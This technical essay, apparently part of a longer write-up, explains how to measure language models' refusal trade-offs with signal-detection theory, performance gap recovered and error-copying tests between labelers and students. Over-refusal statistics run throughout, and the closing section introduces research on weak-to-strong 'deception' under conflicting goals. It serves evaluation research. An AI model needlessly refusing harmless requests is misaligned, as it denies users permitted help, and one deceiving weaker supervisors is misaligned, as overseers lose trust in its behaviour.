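An evaluator with only one operating point per model can use signal-detection theory to tell a better frontier from a moved threshold if the scores for harmless and harmful prompts follow bell curves of equal width. With a full threshold sweep, the evaluator can drop that assumption and compare the models' trade-off curves directly.

### Sensitivity and criterion

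Let H be the share of harmful prompts that a model refuses and F the share of harmless ones, so that F is the over-refusal rate. The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. Sensitivity (d') and criterion (c) are then

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

To derive these formulas, suppose that harmless prompts have a mean score of 0, harmful prompts have a mean score of d', and both have a standard deviation of 1. The model refuses every prompt that scores above a threshold *t*, so z(F) = −*t*. The harmful curve lies d' further to the right, so z(H) = d' − *t*. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) cancels the threshold and leaves d'. Adding them gives d' − 2*t*, and c is minus half of this sum, or *t* − d'/2, which is the distance from the threshold to the midpoint between the two curves.

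A model with its threshold at the midpoint has a c of 0. A model with a positive c refuses less readily, and one with a negative c refuses more readily. Changing the threshold changes c but not d'. Here are the values for the invented models from earlier.

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler | 20% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Shifted student | 10% | 34.4% | 1.68 | 0.44 |
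| Improved student | 10% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Improved and shifted student | 4% | 20% | 2.59 | 0.45 |
| Very permissive student | 4% | 36% | 2.11 | 0.70 |
| Student with a worse frontier | 5% | 60% | 1.39 | 0.95 |
| Ceiling | 5% | 5% | 3.29 | 0 |

The shifted, very permissive and worse-frontier students differ in d', although their pairs of recovered gaps could not distinguish them. The shifted student's d' equals the labeler's, the very permissive student's is higher, and the worse-frontier student's is lower.

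Papers often call a low c "liberal", which is confusing here because a liberal model in this sense refuses more. What a low c means also depends on which response counts as positive. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, it means the model readily rates a damaged building Red.

A model can have a higher d' than another and still be less accurate. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then compared the predictions with what they did. Llama 3.1 405B had a d' of 3.29, but it predicted refusal so readily (c = −0.86) that only 80.0% of its predictions were right. GPT-5.2 had a lower d' (2.40) but a c closer to zero (0.18), and 88.9% of its predictions were right.

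For a chatbot, the evaluator also has to decide whether H counts safe answers as well as refusals. The earlier student refused 60 of 100 harmful requests, answered 30 safely and gave harmful help on 10. If its over-refusal rate is 10%, counting only refusals gives a d' of 1.53, lower than the labeler's 1.68, while counting every reply without harmful help gives 2.56. The first figure measures how selectively the student refuses, and the second is closer to what a developer wants to know about safety. The evaluator can use either definition if it is the same for every model.

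### Zero rates and sampling error

If a model refuses no harmless prompts, F is 0 and z(F) is minus infinity. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, avoid this with a standard correction, which adds half a refusal and one prompt to each count:

H = (harmful prompts refused + 0.5) / (harmful prompts + 1)

F = (harmless prompts refused + 0.5) / (harmless prompts + 1)

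The correction makes the highest possible d' depend on the size of the test set. A model that makes no mistakes on 250 harmless and 600 harmful prompts gets a d' of about 6.0. With 20 harmless and 8 harmful prompts, it would get only 3.6. An evaluator should therefore correct every model's rates, including those that aren't 0 or 1, and use the same prompts for all of them.

The standard error of d' comes from the sampling error of the two rates. If *n*ₕ is the number of harmful prompts, *n*ₛ the number of harmless ones, and φ the height of the bell curve at a given position, it is approximately

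√[ H(1 − H) / (*n*ₕ φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F) / (*n*ₛ φ(z(F))²) ]

With 450 prompts of each kind, the standard error of d' is 0.10 for the labeler, 0.11 for the improved student and 0.14 for the ceiling. It grows as the rates approach 0 or 1, because the curve flattens there, so a single extra error moves z further. The improved student's lead of 0.88 over the labeler has a standard error of 0.15 if the two samples are independent, so the lead is clear. The standard error of c is half that of d'.

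But the labeler and student usually answer the same prompts, so the formula tends to overstate the uncertainty of the difference between them. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* avoids this with a bootstrap that keeps the two answers to each request together.

The same study includes a check that needs no bell curves. Within one set of prompts, let *a* be the number that the student refuses and the labeler answers, and *b* the number for which the reverse holds. The paired log odds are

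log((*a* + 0.5) / (*b* + 0.5))

A positive value means the student refuses more of that set than the labeler does. Suppose *a* is 20 and *b* is 5 for the harmful prompts. The result is 1.32, with a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 2.3. If *a* is 6 and *b* is 18 for the harmless prompts, the result is −1.05, with an interval from about −1.9 to −0.2. This student refuses more harmful prompts and fewer harmless ones, which no change to the labeler's threshold could achieve. Two positive values would show only that the student refuses more prompts of both kinds, not whether its frontier is better than the labeler's.

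### When the bell curves have different widths

Only the order of the scores matters, so they don't have to form bell curves as long as some rescaling would turn both sets into bell curves of equal width. The scores for harmful prompts may easily fail this condition, since some of these prompts are blatant and others are carefully disguised.

Moving a model's refusal threshold can change its d' even when it ranks the prompts exactly as before. Suppose a model separates harmful from harmless prompts with a d' of 4 for the half of the harmful prompts that are blatant and 1 for the half that are disguised. At 20% over-refusal, it complies with 21.9% of all the harmful prompts, for an overall d' of 1.62. Raising the threshold until over-refusal falls to 5% increases harmful compliance to 37.5% and d' to 1.96. With 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts, that increase in d' would be statistically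 significant, and an evaluator who trusted it would report that a student with the higher threshold had improved.

One remedy is to calculate d' separately for blatant and disguised requests, which in this example gives 4 and 1 at either threshold. Another is to plot z(H) against z(F) at a range of thresholds, which gives a straight line with a slope of 1 if the bell curves are equally wide, as d' assumes. In the example, the slope between the two thresholds is about 0.57, so a d' calculated at a single threshold would be misleading.

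*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) used this kind of plot to test whether temperature acts like a threshold. It fitted curves of unequal width to the answers of three language models over 168,000 trials of factual questions. Temperature did not act like a threshold, because raising it moved the criterion and also increased the area under the curve. An evaluator who sweeps temperature to trace a refusal frontier may therefore also be changing the frontier.

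With a score for each prompt, sensitivity can also come from the whole curve. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, uses

d' = √2 × z(area under the curve)

Like the area, d' doesn't depend on the threshold, but it does depend on the prompts. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that their d' estimates changed when they used a smaller set of requests, so a labeler's d' from one benchmark is not a valid baseline for a student tested on another.

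The criterion, c, has the same limitation. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* points out that a benchmark with yes-or-no labels has no fixed zero for c, because the midpoint depends on the benchmark's mix of examples. So a model with a c of 0 on OR-Bench can be showing a quite different degree of caution from one with a c of 0 on XSTest.

### Comparing the curves directly

The simplest comparison is to check whether the student has both lower over-refusal and lower harmful compliance than its labeler, which requires neither bell curves nor a sweep. If both are lower, the student has the better frontier at that point, sampling error aside. The result doesn't show how the two curves compare elsewhere.

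When the student is lower on only one rate, the evaluator can match the student and labeler on harmful compliance and compare their over-refusal. Harmful compliance is the natural rate to match when a developer has set a limit on it. The evaluator needs to vary only one threshold. If the student has a fixed operating point, the evaluator varies the labeler's threshold until both have the same rate of harmful compliance. If the labeler is a person or a closed model, the evaluator varies the student's threshold instead.

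| Student | Harmful compliance of both | Student's over-refusal | Labeler's over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 34.4% | 10% | 10% |
| Improved | 10% | 10% | 34.4% |
| Improved and shifted | 20% | 4% | 20% |
| Very permissive | 36% | 4% | 9.3% |
| Worse frontier | 60% | 5% | 2.6% |

The labeler's figures here come from the bell curves, but in a real comparison they would come from its measured sweep. The last column is easier to explain to a developer than d'. It shows that the labeler would have to refuse more than a third of harmless requests to match the improved student's harmful compliance.

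The answer can depend on where the evaluator matches the student to the labeler. Suppose the model with blatant and disguised prompts is a student of the original labeler.

| Over-refusal of both | Labeler's harmful compliance | Student's harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 48.5% | 37.5% |
| 10% | 34.4% | 30.7% |
| 15% | 25.9% | 25.8% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 21.9% |
| 40% | 7.6% | 11.4% |

The curves cross at about 15% over-refusal. The student is better below that rate because it catches nearly all the blatant requests even with a high threshold, while the labeler is better above it because it catches more of the disguised ones. The areas under the curves are 0.883 for the labeler and 0.879 for the student, so comparing the areas would suggest that training had changed almost nothing.

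Neither model has the better frontier overall. A developer who will accept at most 5% over-refusal should prefer the student, and one who can tolerate 40% should prefer the labeler. The evaluator should choose the range of over-refusal rates to compare before seeing the curves, because otherwise it is easy to find a threshold that favors the student.

### The recovered gap along the curve

Matching the models also gives a version of performance gap recovered (PGR) that a moved threshold cannot inflate. Write F(*x*) for a model's over-refusal rate at the threshold where its harmful compliance is *x*. Then

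PGR at *x* = (labeler's F(*x*) − student's F(*x*)) / (labeler's F(*x*) − ceiling's F(*x*))

For the improved student, this gives the following values.

| Harmful compliance | Labeler's over-refusal | Student's over-refusal | Ceiling's over-refusal | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20.0% | 4.3% | 0.7% | 0.82 |
| 10% | 34.4% | 10.0% | 2.2% | 0.76 |
| 5% | 48.5% | 17.9% | 5.0% | 0.70 |
| 1% | 74.0% | 40.6% | 16.8% | 0.58 |

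The shifted student gets 0 in every row. So does the student whose balanced accuracy earned it a PGR of 0.20.

Matching also removes the need to choose a ceiling with the right threshold. The earlier lenient, balanced and strict ceilings all lie on one curve, so the student's PGR at 20% harmful compliance is 0.82 with any of them. A ceiling that ranks the prompts differently would still change the result.

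A PGR can also use d' in place of a rate. For the improved student it is (2.56 − 1.68) / (3.29 − 1.68), or 0.55. For the same three models, the PGR is 0.77 from areas and 0.82 from needless refusals at 20% harmful compliance. At that level, the student has already removed most of the labeler's needless refusals, and the ceiling can remove only a few more. In d', the remaining distance to the ceiling is almost as large as the distance covered. So if one paper reports 0.82 and another 0.55, the second student is not necessarily worse.

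The PGR at the developer's own limit on harmful compliance and the over-refusal rates used to calculate it are the most useful of these measures. Like any PGR, this one is unreliable when the gap between the labeler and the ceiling is small.

### What system prompts change

Gupta and Tanwisuth tested whether system prompts make models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or only more likely to refuse. They wrote 72 prompts in eight families, which included instructions to answer directly, refuse risky requests, ask for clarification or offer safe help. Each family had three levels of detail, from a vague priority to explicit rules with a fallback for doubtful cases. They tested ten open models on the same 850 requests throughout, 600 harmful and 250 harmless, drawn from HarmBench and XSTest.

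The prompts changed c far more than d'. Prompt family accounted for 28.6% of the variation in c that the other factors left unexplained, but only 8.0% for d'. The average c was 0.553 with prompts to answer and 0.302 with prompts to refuse, and it was lower with prompts to refuse in all 13 models tested. At the average d' of about 2.37, this drop in c corresponds to an increase in refusals from 74% to 81% of harmful requests and from 4.1% to 6.9% of harmless ones. Between the vaguest prompts and the most detailed, c also fell from 0.506 to 0.363, while d' barely changed, from 2.36 to 2.41.

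This makes it more plausible that the prompt from Anthropic's chat product only moved Claude Fable 5.1's threshold. With the prompt, the model's two error rates give a d' of 5.30. If d' was the same without the prompt, the harmful compliance rate of 5.33% implies an over-refusal rate of about 0.01%, which on most test sets would show up as the 0% that Anthropic reported.

Comparisons between models in Gupta and Tanwisuth's study are less reliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest d', at 4.08, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 3.14. Claude Opus 5.5 had 2.88. These three models received only 28 to 30 XSTest requests because of the cost. The set common to all 13 models had 20 harmless requests and 8 harmful ones. In one pass through this set, refusing all 8 harmful requests instead of 7 raises d' by 0.63, more than twice the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Repeating the requests under many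 prompts reduces random variation in the answers but doesn't make the requests more representative.

The study also counts only outright refusals as refusals, so offering a safe alternative to a harmful request counts as a miss. Llama 3.1 8B labeled the responses without seeing the requests. A human rater agreed with the final labels on 72 of 105 responses from the three frontier models, and most of the disagreements were about safe help. The published curves can't show whether two models' frontiers cross, because they are based on each model's average d' and assume equally wide bell curves.

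Laubrock's experiments suggest how much d' can move when an evaluator intends to change only the threshold. He asked language models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, and told them that either 20% or 80% of the texts were AI-written. This should affect only how readily a model answers "AI". Across 72 comparisons, the threshold c changed by an average of 1.19. But d' also changed by an average of 0.14, in no consistent direction, and the confidence interval for that change excluded zero in 28 comparisons. In the 14 comparisons where no model gave nearly the same answer to every text, d' changed by an average of 0.10, and the interval excluded zero in three.

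Judging authorship is a different task from refusing requests, and many of these models performed close to chance on it. Still, a d' gain of 0.1 for a student is weak evidence of a better frontier, even when it is statistically significant. The evaluator should check whether the gain persists under a different system prompt.

### Training that moves the threshold

A student can learn a moved threshold from its labels. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* shows this with questions about whether to use a tool, such as a humidifier in a room that is either very dry or dangerously wet. The researchers steered a model to say yes more readily by strengthening an internal signal. They then trained an unsteered copy to match the steered model's answer probabilities and, for comparison, trained other copies on correct answers.

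These measures of sensitivity and criterion differ slightly from d' and c. Each question has a known amount of evidence for using the tool. Sensitivity is how steeply the share of yes answers rises with that evidence, and the criterion is the amount of evidence at which half of the model's answers are yes.

| Model | Sensitivity at first | After copying | After correct labels | Criterion at first | After copying | After correct labels |
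|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | 0.55 | 1.09 | 2.33 | −2.11 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 1.22 | 1.88 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.36 | 0.35 | 1.56 | 2.17 | 0.30 | −0.41 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.59 | 0.42 | 1.16 | above 3 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

Copying the steered model made all four students more willing to say yes, though the change for Gemma fell just short of significance. None of their sensitivities changed significantly, but this doesn't prove that sensitivity stayed the same. The researchers could rule out a change of more than 0.12 for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma, but not for the other two. Accuracy rose by one to five points because all four models had started out too reluctant to say yes.

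Correct labels raised every student's sensitivity, improved accuracy by 17 to 24 points, and brought the criterion close to zero. The criterion changed partly because this measure of it is roughly c divided by d', which shrinks as sensitivity grows. For Qwen3-8B, the gain in sensitivity alone would have lowered the criterion only from 2.33 to about 1, so the labels must have moved the threshold as well.

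The copying result shows that a student can inherit its labeler's readiness to act without a detectable change in its ability to discriminate. It doesn't show how often this happens in weak-to-strong training, because the labeler and student were the same model, the student learned from probabilities instead of plain labels, and the task was not refusal. The gain from correct labels also didn't carry over to other benchmarks, where d' rose for some students and fell for others. A student that improves on prompts resembling its training data may therefore have no better frontier elsewhere.

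The same researchers found that an apparent criterion may be a preference for a word. They reversed some questions, for example by asking whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" meant using it. For three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B, most of the apparent reluctance to act was a preference for answering "no". A student that has learned to output "refuse" and "answer" could similarly prefer one of those words, so both the student and its labeler are worth testing with reversed questions.

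### When a model still recognizes harm but refuses less

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal, either because the model loses the distinction between harmful and harmless requests or because it acts on that distinction less. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) looked inside 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models to distinguish between these explanations. The fine-tuning data included general instructions, code and school mathematics.

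They first trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to separate harmful from harmless requests in each original model. They then applied the same probes, unchanged, to 138 fine-tuned versions. Harmful compliance had risen by at least 10 points in 84 of them. At the last word or word fragment of the request, the probes still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138, with an area under the curve of at least 0.9987. One of these versions, based on Ministral 8B, complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

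The change appeared slightly later, at the last piece of formatting before the model begins its answer. There, the models whose refusals had weakened kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% for the others. The probe's scores for harmful requests had moved toward those for harmless ones, which had not changed.

Fine-tuning seems to have done more than move the refusal threshold. A higher threshold should let through the requests that were closest to it before, but the original models' scores at that position poorly predicted which requests got through. The area under the curve ranged from 0.45 to 0.68 across models, where 0.5 is chance. Some harmful requests had drifted much further than others. The models still represented harm, but the order in which they were inclined to refuse requests may have changed, in which case their behavioral frontiers would have changed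 too. Cao and colleagues didn't trace those frontiers, and they caution that a probe shows what information is present, not whether the model uses it.

The near-perfect separation is also partly due to the test set, whose harmful and harmless requests came from different sources. On requests from other sources, the probes were weaker even in the original models, and the models with weakened refusals kept a median of 84% of the original separation at the end of the request. A probe can therefore suggest why a student's refusals are worse than its labeler's, but comparing their frontiers requires measuring how the two models behave.

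Cao and colleagues also repeated the same training with three random seeds, and the resulting models differed in harmful compliance by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. If over-refusal stays the same, a rise in harmful compliance from 20% to 25% lowers d' by 0.17. A single student could therefore appear to have a worse frontier than its labeler only because of its seed, and an average over several students can hide opposite changes in individual runs.

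### A real case: Gemma before and after preference training

In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) trained Gemma 4 12B on preferences between pairs of replies. Llama 3.3 70B recorded facts about each prompt and reply, such as whether the prompt asked for step-by-step instructions, and fixed rules turned those facts into a preference. In a second condition, the same Llama model judged the replies directly. The two methods gave opposite preferences for 93 of 443 pairs.

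Lyu and Rahmani tested Gemma on 1,319 harmless prompts from the hard subset of OR-Bench and on the benchmark's 655 toxic prompts. The refusal rates after training are averages over five seeds. They don't report d' or c, so the values below are calculated from their refusal rates, assuming normal distributions with equal variance.

| Gemma 4 12B | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts refused | d' | c |
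|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.19% | 86.11% | 1.21 | −0.48 |
| Rule-based labels, 465 pairs | 40.82% | 84.98% | 1.27 | −0.40 |
| Rule-based labels, 443 pairs | 40.47% | 85.01% | 1.28 | −0.40 |
| Direct judgments, 443 pairs | 45.58% | 84.76% | 1.14 | −0.46 |

Training on the 465 pairs made Gemma refuse prompts of every kind less often. Its c rose by 0.08 and its d' by 0.06. If the results before and after training came from independent sets of prompts, the change in d' would have a standard error of about 0.10, so it would be well within sampling error.

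But Gemma answered the same prompts both times, so the earlier standard error is too large. Lyu and Rahmani publish intervals for the changes in both refusal rates that account for the shared prompts and for variation between seeds. These imply a standard error of about 0.024 for the change in d', and a 95% interval from roughly 0.01 to 0.11. The gain is probably more than chance, but it is smaller than the average change in d' that Laubrock saw when he changed only the stated share of AI texts. It also depends on the assumption that the bell curves for toxic and harmless prompts are equally wide. If the scores for toxic prompts were spread about a fifth more widely, a moved threshold alone would be compatible with the data.

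The comparison is clearer in the last two rows of the table, where both sets of labels cover the same 443 pairs. The rule-based labels led to 5.11 points less over-refusal than the direct judgments, while refusal of toxic prompts differed by only 0.24 points, too little to detect. Because refusal of toxic prompts was nearly equal, the result favors the rule-based labels without relying much on the bell-curve assumption behind d'. The difference in d' is 0.14, with a standard error of about 0.03. Changing only the labels therefore seems to have changed how selectively Gemma refused, at least on this benchmark.

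These results don't show whether Gemma copied or improved on its labeler. The labeler, Llama 3.3 70B, is the larger model, and Lyu and Rahmani didn't measure its refusals on the same prompts. They detected refusals by searching for typical phrases in the first 400 characters of each reply, so the 15.02% of toxic prompts that Gemma didn't refuse after training on the 465 pairs is not its harmful compliance rate.

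## Testing whether the student copies the labeler's particular mistakes

A student can have a better frontier than its labeler and still repeat many of the labeler's mistakes. To find out how many, an evaluator has to compare the two models prompt by prompt.

### Same error rate, different mistakes

Suppose a labeler wrongly refuses 200 of 1,000 harmless prompts. Two students also refuse 200 each, and the ceiling refuses 50.

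| Model | Refusals among the labeler's 200 mistakes | Refusals among the other 800 | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 160 | 40 | 20% |
| Student B | 40 | 160 | 20% |
| Ceiling | 20 | 30 | 5% |

Students A and B have the same over-refusal rate. Student A repeats 80% of the labeler's mistakes, while Student B refuses one in five prompts whether or not the labeler refused them, so its mistakes are independent of the labeler's.

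Some of the 200 prompts would mislead the strong model even if it had trained on gold labels, and the ceiling shows roughly how many. Subtracting them gives a measure of excess copying, which is a construction for this problem and not a published metric:

excess copying = (student's share − ceiling's share) / (1 − ceiling's share)

Each share is the fraction of the labeler's mistakes that a model repeats. The shares are 0.8 for Student A, 0.2 for Student B and 0.1 for the ceiling, so Student A scores (0.8 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.78 and Student B scores (0.2 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.11. A student scores 0 if it repeats no more of the mistakes than the ceiling does, and 1 if it repeats them all.

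Student B's 0.11 is not evidence of copying, because this student refuses more than the ceiling whether or not the labeler was right. On the 800 prompts that the labeler answered correctly, the same formula gives 0.17 for Student B and 0.01 for Student A. An evaluator should compute the value on both sets of prompts and suspect copying only when it is clearly higher on the labeler's mistakes.

Excess copying needs a separate calculation for harmful prompts. Suppose the labeler gives harmful help on 200 of 1,000 harmful prompts, and the ceiling does so on 30 of those 200. If Student A does so on 60 of the 200, its excess copying is (0.3 − 0.15)/0.85 = 0.18. Student A has copied most of the labeler's needless refusals but few of its harmful answers, and a single figure for both kinds of mistake would hide that difference.

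A more established measure is error consistency, which *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced to compare the mistakes of image classifiers and people. Error consistency is Cohen's kappa computed on whether each model is right or wrong on each item. Student A and the labeler are both right or both wrong on 92% of the harmless prompts. For Student B and the labeler, the figure is 68%. Two models that each made independent errors on 20% of the prompts would also be expected to match on 68%, so kappa is (92 − 68)/(100 − 68) = 0.75 for Student A and 0 for Student B.

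Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) proved in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two models have equal error rates, kappa is the probability that one copies the other's response, if it otherwise responds independently. If Student A copied the labeler's response 75% of the time and refused a random fifth of the remaining prompts, it would repeat 80% of the labeler's mistakes.

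This interpretation fails when the student's and labeler's error rates differ. If the student refuses only 100 harmless prompts, all among the 200 that the labeler refuses, kappa is just 0.62, even though the labeler also made every one of the student's mistakes. Kappa is also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, its 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 items. The estimate of excess copying depends on even fewer items because it uses only the prompts the labeler got wrong, which would be about 50 in a set of 250 harmless prompts.

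It is tempting to skip all this and treat disagreement with the labeler as a sign of improvement. Some theory points that way. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) describes a family of results of the form

student's error ≤ labeler's error − (misfit − ε)

where misfit is the discrepancy between the student's predictions and the labeler's labels, and ε is a remainder. But the remainder can be large. Student A disagrees with its labeler on 80 harmless prompts and Student B on 320, and neither is more accurate than the labeler. Student B corrects 160 mistakes and makes 160 new ones.

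### Prompts that are hard for every model

Models that never learned from each other still share mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge the same true and false claims. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

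*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

For the models' written answers, the average correlation was 0.25. If refusals behave the same way, two models that each wrongly refuse 20% of harmless prompts would both refuse 4% + 0.25 × 16%, or 8%, of those prompts, where the 4% is the overlap expected by chance. A student that copied nothing would then repeat 80 of the labeler's 200 mistakes, twice the 40 expected by chance. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgments from their internal activity, the correlation was 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families. Many weak-to-strong studies use a labeler and a student from the same family.

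*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 language models it tested failed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Two models that are both wrong about a harmless prompt always make the same mistake, because the only possible mistake is to refuse it. Mislabeled test prompts add to the overlap. If a prompt with a "harmless" gold label is really dangerous, a good labeler, student and ceiling will all refuse it and seem to share a mistake.

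Correcting for the ceiling's share removes much of this shared difficulty, but the formula assumes that the student repeats all of the ceiling's mistakes. If Student B refused only 10 of the 20 prompts that the ceiling refuses, it would repeat 30 of the labeler's other 180 mistakes, a rate of 0.17 rather than the formula's 0.11. When prompt-level results are available, it is better to exclude the prompts that the ceiling gets wrong and count how many of the remaining mistakes the student repeats.

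Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) divided their test data this way in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, for 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. Where the labeler was wrong and the ceiling was right, students gave the right answer 71.9% of the time on average and repeated the labeler's mistake the other 28.1%. Where the labeler was right and the ceiling was wrong, students were right 42.2% of the time, so the weak labels may also have taught them things that gold labels didn't.

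The average accuracies in that study were 79.2% for the labeler, 82.5% for the student and 86.3% for the ceiling, which gives a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.46. The PGR alone wouldn't show that the student still made 28.1% of the avoidable mistakes. Not all of these were copied, though, because the strong models averaged only 75.1% before training and must have made some of them already. Scoring the untrained student on the same prompts would show how many it already made.

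Goel and colleagues also found that students gained more on tasks where their mistakes before training differed from the labeler's. The correlation between the similarity of the two models' mistakes and the student's gain was −0.85, and still −0.35 after they accounted for the difference in accuracy between the models. A developer can measure this similarity before training the student.

### How often students agreed with wrong labels

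Burns and colleagues studied copying through agreement, the share of test examples on which the student and the labeler give the same answer. A student that was always right would agree with its labeler exactly as often as the labeler was right, so any agreement above the labeler's accuracy must include shared mistakes. Student A, for example, agrees with the labeler on 92% of harmless prompts, while the labeler is right on only 80%. Agreement below the labeler's accuracy doesn't rule out shared mistakes. Student B agrees with the labeler on only 68% of harmless prompts but still shares 40 of its mistakes.

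With ordinary training on language tasks, chess and reward modeling, the student's agreement with its labeler was often well above the labeler's accuracy. Burns and colleagues then separated the examples the labeler got right from those it got wrong. Larger students agreed with the wrong labels less often than smaller ones did, even though larger models have more capacity to learn the labeler's quirks.

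Copying also grew during training. When the labeler was much weaker, students often improved at first and then got worse before they had seen all the data once. Stopping each run at its best point would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points on language tasks and 5 on reward modeling, but finding that point requires gold labels.

To reduce copying, Burns and colleagues added a confidence loss, a training term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer even when the label contradicts it. On language tasks, students then agreed with the labeler less often, mainly because they repeated fewer of its mistakes. For the weakest labeler and the largest student, the median PGR rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. In a few cases, the student agreed with the gold labels more often than with the labels it had trained on.

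Later results are less consistent. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) tested the confidence loss on three question-answering datasets with GPT-2 as the labeler. PGR was 61% on SciQ, 27% on CosmosQA and −11% on BoolQ. Ordinary training had a positive PGR on all three, so the confidence loss made the result worse on BoolQ. The paper's own method, which uses a classifier to predict whether the student already knows the answer, raised PGR on BoolQ to 15%. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) proposes retraining the student on the examples where it is most confident, a related remedy for labelers with systematic biases.

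The agreement analysis doesn't separate needless refusals from dangerous lapses, as a study of a safety trade-off would need to. A student that dropped half of its labeler's needless refusals and kept all of its dangerous lapses could have the same agreement as one that did the opposite. The confidence loss could also strengthen a tendency to refuse that the student had before training. Burns and colleagues didn't subtract the ceiling model's mistakes, so some of the agreement on wrong labels probably comes from hard examples.

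Their experiments with artificial labels are better evidence about copying, because they varied the kind of mistake while keeping its frequency the same. When they flipped labels at random, students became much more accurate than the labels. When they flipped the labels of the longest prompts, students learned the mistakes much faster than they learned a real weak model's mistakes. In the most extreme version, they added a sentence to each prompt that stated the labeler's verdict ("I think this is correct. What do you think?"). Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss.

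A labeler's accuracy doesn't determine how much a student copies the labeler's mistakes. Li and Cai reach the same conclusion in theory, using two sets of labelers, each with an average squared error of 5. The student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other, depending on whether the student can represent the largest component of the labelers' error. A refusal labeler that reacts to the word "kill" makes mistakes that are very easy to represent, so I expect a student to copy them more readily than scattered misjudgments.

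Researchers disagree about why students don't copy all of their labeler's mistakes. The usual explanations are that the student has more capacity than the labeler, that its training penalizes complicated solutions more heavily, or that training stops early. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) presents a case in linear regression where the student improves on its labeler even though none of these conditions holds.

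### Training the same student from two labelers

Mistakes that the student shares with the labeler are only indirect evidence that the labels caused them. A stronger test is to change the labels and see whether the student changes too. The evaluator trains two copies of the strong model on the same prompts, using labels from two labelers with equal sensitivity (d') but different criteria (c).

The easiest way to get such a pair is to run one labeler at two thresholds. Suppose its d' is 1.68, as before, and the thresholds give criteria of −0.6 and +0.6. The two sets of labels then differ on about a third of the prompts of each kind. Suppose also that both students reach a d' of 2.56.

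| Model | c | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious labeler | −0.6 | 40.5% | 7.5% |
| Lenient labeler | +0.6 | 7.5% | 40.5% |
| Student of the cautious labeler | −0.3 | 16.3% | 5.7% |
| Student of the lenient labeler | +0.4 | 4.6% | 18.9% |

The labelers differ by 1.2 and the students by 0.7, so the students reproduce 58% (0.7/1.2) of the labelers' difference. Yet each student has lower rates of both errors than its labeler. A student can therefore improve on its labeler's frontier and still inherit much of the labeler's caution or leniency.

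Both students get the same prompts, so hard prompts can't explain the difference between them. The evaluator can also check the prompts where the two sets of labels differ. If the students have learned their labelers' thresholds, their answers should also differ on many of those prompts, with each student matching its own labeler.

The student's operating point before training is a necessary control. With only the cautious labeler, a student that ends at −0.3 may have moved halfway toward its labeler from a neutral 0, or it may have been at −0.3 before it saw any labels, in which case they had no net effect on its criterion. In the two-labeler test, the starting point shows which labels moved the model. If it started at +0.4, only the cautious labels moved it. If it started near +0.12, the results fit a blend of 58% labeler and 42% starting point. If it started at −1, both students became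 more lenient, and something about the training other than the labeler's threshold must have contributed.

With 450 harmful and 450 harmless test prompts, the 95% interval around the 58% runs from roughly 43% to 74%. This interval includes only the uncertainty from sampling prompts, so several training runs per labeler are also needed to average out differences between random seeds.

This two-labeler test is a proposal. The closest experiment so far is the one on tool use, where models learned from a copy of themselves that was steered in only one direction.

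### Conflicting goals and the "deception score"

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, studied students that learn harmlessness from a weak labeler and helpfulness from another source. They trained labelers on 4,000 pairs of replies in which humans had marked the more harmless reply. The labelers then judged another 4,000 pairs, and stronger models trained on those judgments. The models ranged from GPT-2 to Mistral-7B, with extra tests on Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters.

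Each student was trained under three conditions. The first used only the weak harmlessness labels. The second added 4,000 pairs with human labels for helpfulness. The third used an artificial penalty that pushed the student further toward the harmful reply whenever it already preferred that reply.

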